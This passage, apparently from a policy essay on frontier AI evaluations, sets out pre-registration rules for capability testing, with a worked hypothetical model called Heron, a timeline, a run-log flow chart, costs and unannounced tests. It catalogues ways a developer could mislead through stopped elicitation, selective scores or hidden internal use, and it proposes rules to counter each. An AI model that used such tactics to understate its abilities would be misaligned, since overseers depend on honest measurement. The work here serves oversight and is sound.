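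If nobody has that access, the company could at least sign a statement. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A signed checklist is weaker evidence than direct observation, but a company would find a false answer harder to excuse than an omission.

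### A worked example

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron, and on Monday 1 February 2027, day 0, it files a plan. One part covers a hacking test with 200 tasks and a threshold of 0.80:

- The model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and solves the task if any attempt succeeds.
- Testers search for better prompts and tools for at least 28 days and run the whole test once a week. They stop at the first weekly check where the best score has risen by less than 0.02 in 14 days.
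- If a new checkpoint triggers another round, the search resumes for at least 14 days under the same plateau rule.
- Testers then freeze the best set-up and run it on 200 new tasks, using both the release version and its helpful-only version. The higher score counts.
- If that score is above 0.70, the company treats Heron as over the threshold.

The last rule creates a safety margin of 0.10. On the smooth elicitation curve used earlier, the plateau rule would end the search on day 77, with about 0.02 of the model's ability still undiscovered. That leaves 0.08 for luck and for methods nobody has thought of yet.

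| Day | Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 February | The company files its plan |
| 1 to 14 | 2 to 15 February | Testers examine Heron-1 before other staff can use it |
| 15 | 16 February | Staff begin using Heron-1 with limited permissions |
| 30 | 3 March | The company amends the token budget |
| 42 | 15 March | Heron-2 becomes the release candidate, and outside evaluators receive it for 20 business days |
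| 56 | 29 March | The search on Heron-1 reaches a plateau |
| 57 to 60 | 30 March to 2 April | Testers run the frozen set-up on Heron-2 |
| 63 | 5 April | Further training produces Heron-3, which gains 0.04 on the quick benchmark and triggers a new round |
| 70 to 81 | 12 to 23 April | Outside evaluators test Heron-3 for ten business days |
| 77 | 19 April | The search on Heron-3 reaches a plateau |
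| 78 to 81 | 20 to 23 April | Testers run the frozen set-up on Heron-3 |
| 84 | 26 April | The company's leaders receive all the results |
| 91 | 3 May | They approve the release with stronger safeguards |
| 98 | 10 May | The company releases Heron-3 and publishes its report |

The search uses a helpful-only version of Heron-1. On day 14 the best score is 0.52, but it is still rising quickly, so the company limits what the model can do inside its systems.

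| Day | Tokens per attempt | Best score so far | Gain over 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 million | 0.41 | Too early |
| 14 | 50 million | 0.52 | Too early |
| 21 | 50 million | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 28 | 50 million | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 35 | 100 million | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 42 | 100 million | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 49 | 100 million | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 56 | 100 million | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The company amended the plan once, to double the token budget. By day 30, it could see from the log that the model had solved nine tasks only after using more than 40 million of its 50 million tokens, so the limit was probably cutting off other successes. The company filed this reason along with the four weekly scores it already had. Readers have little cause for suspicion, since a larger budget could only make the result less convenient for the company. They would have more cause if the company had halved the budget after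 a score of 0.66.

On the new tasks, Heron-2's helpful-only version scored 0.66, low enough to count as below the threshold. Heron-3's helpful-only version scored 0.73, and its release version, which refused some tasks, scored 0.69. The higher score counts, so the company has to treat Heron-3 as over the threshold. With 200 tasks the standard error is about 0.03, so the model's true score may be 0.70 or lower. But the company accepted the risk of a false alarm when it set the margin, and it can't revisit that decision now that it knows the score.

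### A flow chart for the report

Trial reports that follow CONSORT usually include a diagram that counts the patients at each stage and explains why some dropped out. Heron's report could do the same for checkpoints and attempts:

1. The company saved 24 checkpoints between 1 February and 5 April.
2. It left 21 out of full testing, because none had gained 0.03 on the quick benchmark and nobody had proposed using or releasing them.
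3. It fully tested three: Heron-1, Heron-2 and Heron-3.
4. For the final test of Heron-3, it planned 2,000 attempts, half with each version.
5. The software crashed in 40 attempts, and testers repeated all 40.
6. The release version refused in 112 attempts and the helpful-only version in 6. Testers counted these as failures.
7. Reviewers found cheating in 9 attempts and counted these as failures too.
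8. The release version solved 138 of the 200 tasks (0.69), and the helpful-only version solved 146 (0.73).
9. The company applied the safeguards for a model over the threshold.

A reader who disagrees with how the testers counted refusals or cheating can see how many attempts this affects. The outside body can compare every number with the log.

### What Heron's report could have claimed

Without these rules, the company could have published several reassuring reports about Heron without inventing a single score.

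| Rule | Misleading report that the rule prevents |
|---|---|
| Test before internal use | "We tested Heron before release", although staff had already used it for weeks |
| Minimum search and plateau | A score of 0.52, from a search that ended on day 14 |
| Dated amendments | The same 0.52, after the company quietly cut the planned search from 28 days to 14 |
| New round after later training | Heron-2's score of 0.66, under the name of the stronger Heron-3 |
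| Higher of two versions | A score of 0.69, lowered by refusals |
| Margin fixed in advance | A score of 0.73, described as safely below 0.80 |
| Complete run log | The lowest of several final scores, with no mention of the others |
| Minimum window for evaluators | "Outside experts tested Heron", after a few days with Heron-2 |
| Publication of shelved models | No report at all, if the company had cancelled Heron |

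Some of these closely resemble real cases, such as the first edition of o1's card and the missing scores for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The rules would have put the missing facts on record, whatever the company's motives.

### Cost and delay

The computing would be cheap for a frontier developer. Each full run of the test has 1,000 attempts, which would cost about $10,000 at AISI's average of $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and at most twice that with the higher limit. Heron needed four runs at the lower limit and eleven at the higher one, which would cost at most $260,000 in total. Tests in other areas and the specialists' time would add to this.

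Delay is a more serious objection. The company released Heron-3 five weeks after the model finished training. Lotz reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's chief executive called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A five-week delay for every major model would be a serious disadvantage for a company whose rivals didn't follow the same rules.

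Some of that delay is avoidable. If the company had released Heron-2 instead of training it further, the same steps would have finished two weeks sooner. A company can also save time by applying a threshold's safeguards from the start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, though it would still need to rule out that the model had reached the next threshold. The rest of the delay is needed to find out what the model can do, and a company will accept it more easily if its competitors face the same delay.

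### Small updates

Heron took 14 weeks from plan to release, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks apart. A company releasing models about every ten weeks would have to run two schedules at once. It would also release many smaller updates that don't justify a month of elicitation.

A lighter track could cover any update that scores less than 0.03 above the last fully tested model on the quick benchmark. Testers would rerun the automated tests with the frozen set-up, which takes days, and publish the scores next to that model's. Every update has to be compared with that same model. If the company compared each update only with the one before, ten updates that each added 0.02 could raise the score by 0.20 without triggering a full round.

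Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators at least 20 business days even for minor updates. This is impractical if updates arrive every week. The company could instead give evaluators permanent AL1 access and let them choose which updates to examine. An update that adds a new tool or lets several agents work together should go on the full track regardless of its benchmark score, because a quick set of questions may not measure what the change makes possible.

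### Training around known dates

If a company waits until just after a six-monthly review to start using a strong model, the trigger for internal use should still lead to testing, but only if the company admits the use. Unannounced tests would make hiding a model riskier. On a randomly chosen day, evaluators would ask for the most capable model in use anywhere in the company and run the automated tests on it.

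Suppose reviews are 180 days apart and a company secretly uses a model for 60 of those days. One unannounced test has a one in three chance of falling within that period. The chance that at least one test does rises to 56% with two tests and 70% with three. The evaluators need a reliable list of models in use, or they could pick the right day and receive the wrong model. Embedded evaluators could check the list themselves, and they could start a test without warning because they would already have access.

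### Elements that work alone

A company could adopt some of these rules without the rest. The run log is the most useful on its own, especially if the company publishes the number of checkpoints and attempts, the dates and all the scores. It takes little work, and readers could see if a reported 0.66 was the lowest of five results. Publishing the results of shelved models would also help, as would giving evaluators more time with a helpful-only version.

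A dated plan takes almost as little effort, but somebody has to compare it with what happened. A plateau rule helps the testers even if they don't publish it, because it stops them from giving up after a low score in the second week. Outsiders gain little from an unpublished rule, though. Fixed test dates are the weakest element on their own, because a company that controls the checkpoint and the amount of elicitation can meet every date and still report a score that is much too low.
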